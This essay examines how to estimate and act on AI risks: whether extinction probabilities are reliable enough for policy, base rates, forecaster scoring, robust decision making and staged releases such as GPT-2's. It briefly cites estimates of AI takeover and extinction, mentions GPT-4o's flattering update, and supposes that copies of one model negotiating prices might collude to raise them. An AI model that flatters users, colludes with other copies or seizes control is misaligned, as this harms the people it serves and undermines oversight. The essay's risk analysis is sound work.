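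Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this reasoning. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see a clean record even if such disasters were common. Nobody could have known beforehand that the original conclusion would hold, but when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw, they got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

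If a developer puts a risk at one in a million, an unknown flaw in its argument could mean that the risk is much higher, but not much lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues accept that for most forecasts, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. For a forecast of 10%, a small chance that the argument is flawed hardly matters in either direction.

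A safety case can succeed even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound only one time in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same test results are not independent.

The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is unsound, because nobody knows how to estimate it. The total risk is about 2 in a million if this probability is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and about 101 in a million if it is 1 in 100. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that one in a million is too confident than for producing a replacement estimate.

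### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

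An insurer estimates a driver's risk by induction from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which data it uses. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether people will build an AI far more capable than themselves or lose control of it.

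In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff still applied these classes, and several others, to a future AI with greater general abilities than humans. Different ways of combining the classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that the AI causes human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that it would control.

Defenders of forecasting can say that these results count against extreme views in both directions, because even 1 in 10,000 is far too high to ignore and most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest, and that the analyst's choices matter more than the data. For example, Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, and gets results from 0.6%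 to 6.3%. The low figure implies a list of about 81 inventions, and the high figure implies about seven categories of similar inventions, so grouping the same history differently changes the estimate tenfold. Laplace's rule would nearly double both figures.

Steinhardt's base rates are also evidence for both sides. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about one event every 50 years, or 2% a year. For events that kill 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, or roughly a 5% chance in 25 years. Large catastrophes are therefore a normal part of history. But all 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, and none of the many technologies invented in that period directly caused one. Steinhardt still worries about AI because it can copy itself and adapt like a pathogen, and coordinate like an army.

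The 0.2% annual figure comes from a pattern in which events ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. The pattern fails for smaller disasters. It predicts that events killing 0.1% of people occur about once every five years, but the record shows about one every 12. It might fail for larger disasters too, but 0.2% a year implies only about one such event since 1500, which is too few to check.

Forecasters who have no track record to rely on can sometimes deduce a forecast from a good theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no theory of technology or politics lets forecasters do the same for AI.

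*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies most directly to this demand for well-founded numbers, comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is helpful, but the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas people disagree about what the equivalent evidence would be for AI.

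**Subjective judgement.** The remaining option is to ask people for their best guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts gave a figure close to zero. Long discussion doesn't seem to resolve such disagreements. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

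Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters and a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

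That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck in the events they get hides the difference in skill. If both predict the same events, they disagree only about those with a true probability below 1%. With ε for the 1% floor, the better forecaster's average advantage per event is about ε²/4, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. The number of forecasts needed for 95% confidence is then

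2.7 × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 2.7 ÷ (ε²/4) ≈ 108,000

If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 events are enough to catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. For dangers like data breaches, this makes exaggeration easier to detect than the essay suggests. The essay's conclusion still holds for human extinction, the case it was about, because nobody can collect 1,100 separate opportunities for it to occur.

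The essay also gives reasons to expect the guesses to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. Under the scoring rule, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up.

I don't think any of this supports ignoring the risk. A government that sets the estimates aside still has to decide what to do, and calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but as a reader comments below the essay, it's hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They have a stronger case for placing the burden of proof on those who would restrict other people's freedom, although a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk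 on people who never agreed to it.

The argument works best against policies that depend on the exact number. If a burdensome restriction is worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%, these forecasts can't justify it. The forecasts matter much less for a minor precaution that would be worthwhile at either figure.

### Ordinary harms are a different question

These objections don't apply to forecasts of fraud, bad medical advice or fake searches. Such harms happen often enough to be counted, and the results arrive within weeks or months, so a forecaster can learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, partly because a good record on those questions is evidence of future accuracy. They also say forecasts of extinction may be useful to companies, and object only to their use in public policy.

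The dispute about extinction does not excuse a developer's vague forecasts of everyday misuse. A good record of forecasting misuse is also weak evidence that the developer's estimate of a catastrophe is right. For harms between these extremes, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week, forecasters can at least check their predictions of smaller attacks.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

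A developer with no track record can give a range and check whether its decision would change within that range. In the safety argument example, the risk was between two and 101 in a million. If the developer's limit is 200 in a million, it doesn't need a more precise figure. If the limit is five in a million, it needs a better argument to show that the risk is below it.

When even the range is in dispute, the developer can look for a choice that works tolerably well whichever estimate is right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions can lead to bad decisions and undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised. He and colleagues at RAND developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each of a few possible decisions would turn out in many futures,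 often thousands. They look for the conditions under which each decision fails, change the decision to cope with them, and run the model again. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using such methods for AI policy.

The table shows a small version, in millions of dollars. The invented model would bring a net benefit of $80 million if harms occur at the forecast rate, and a net loss of $320 million if they are 21 times as common. The example assumes that a staged release would delay most users and lose a tenth of the uses. If the problem showed up early, the developer would stop after a hundredth of the planned uses.

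| What turns out to be true | Release to everyone | Release in stages | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms occur at the forecast rate | +80 | +72 | 0 |
| Harms are 21 times as common, and this shows early | −320 | −3 | 0 |
| Harms are 21 times as common, but this shows only afterwards | −320 | −288 | 0 |

If only the top two rows are possible, staging the release is the robust choice. It gives up $8 million if all goes well and avoids nearly all of the loss if it doesn't. Staging is better than releasing to everyone as long as the chance of the middle row is above about 2.5%, so someone who puts that chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree to stage.

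The bottom row shows where staging fails. If only that row and the top one were possible, staging would be better than withholding the model only if the chance of the late discovery were below 20%. The developer doesn't have to know whether the chance is 2% or 10%, but it needs a reason to think it's below 20%. It could also change the plan, for example by paying outsiders to look for harms that users wouldn't report, which would move some of the bottom row's probability to the middle row.

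Robust decision making still depends on judgments about probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the table had a row in which the model caused human extinction, every kind of release would fail in it. Leaving that row out amounts to treating the probability of extinction as close to zero. As with any list of scenarios, the method also can't test a decision against a future nobody thought of.

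### Staged release and what it cannot reveal

Releasing a new system in stages builds a track record while limiting the damage if something goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a way to manage staged release for new systems in general, using safe operation at one scale to justify moving to a larger one.

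How fast the stages can grow depends on the starting belief. With Laplace's assumption, the chance that the next m uses are free of failures after n failure-free uses is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, a developer that has seen 1,000 clean uses and wants a 90% chance of no failure in the next stage can allow only 111 more. If the developer was instead 90% sure from the start that the system had no flaw that could cause the failure, and applied Laplace's assumption only to the other 10%, the same 1,000 uses would make it 99.99% sure that the failure will never happen, and it could release the system to everyone. Almost all of the difference comes from the developer's initial 90% belief, which the trial didn't test.

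OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation and spam. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But each version was more capable than the last, so experience with the smaller ones was only limited evidence about how people would use the largest. OpenAI also couldn't take a version back once people had downloaded it.

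In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It started with a small set of organisations, planned to add ChatGPT's paying users within days, and limited the model's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of approved testers. A few days can be enough to catch an obvious fault, as with the flattering update to GPT-4o, but not a fraud that victims discover on their next bank statement. The limit on cybersecurity abilities can last longer, but approved testers are unlikely to use the model as criminals would.

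Even a longer trial would miss very rare failures and problems that appear only at scale. If thousands of companies let copies of one model negotiate prices with each other, the copies might all raise prices together, which a trial with ten companies would probably not show. The people harmed may also be outside the trial and unable to know that an AI model was involved. The developer would then receive no complaints and might take that as a reason to move to the next stage.
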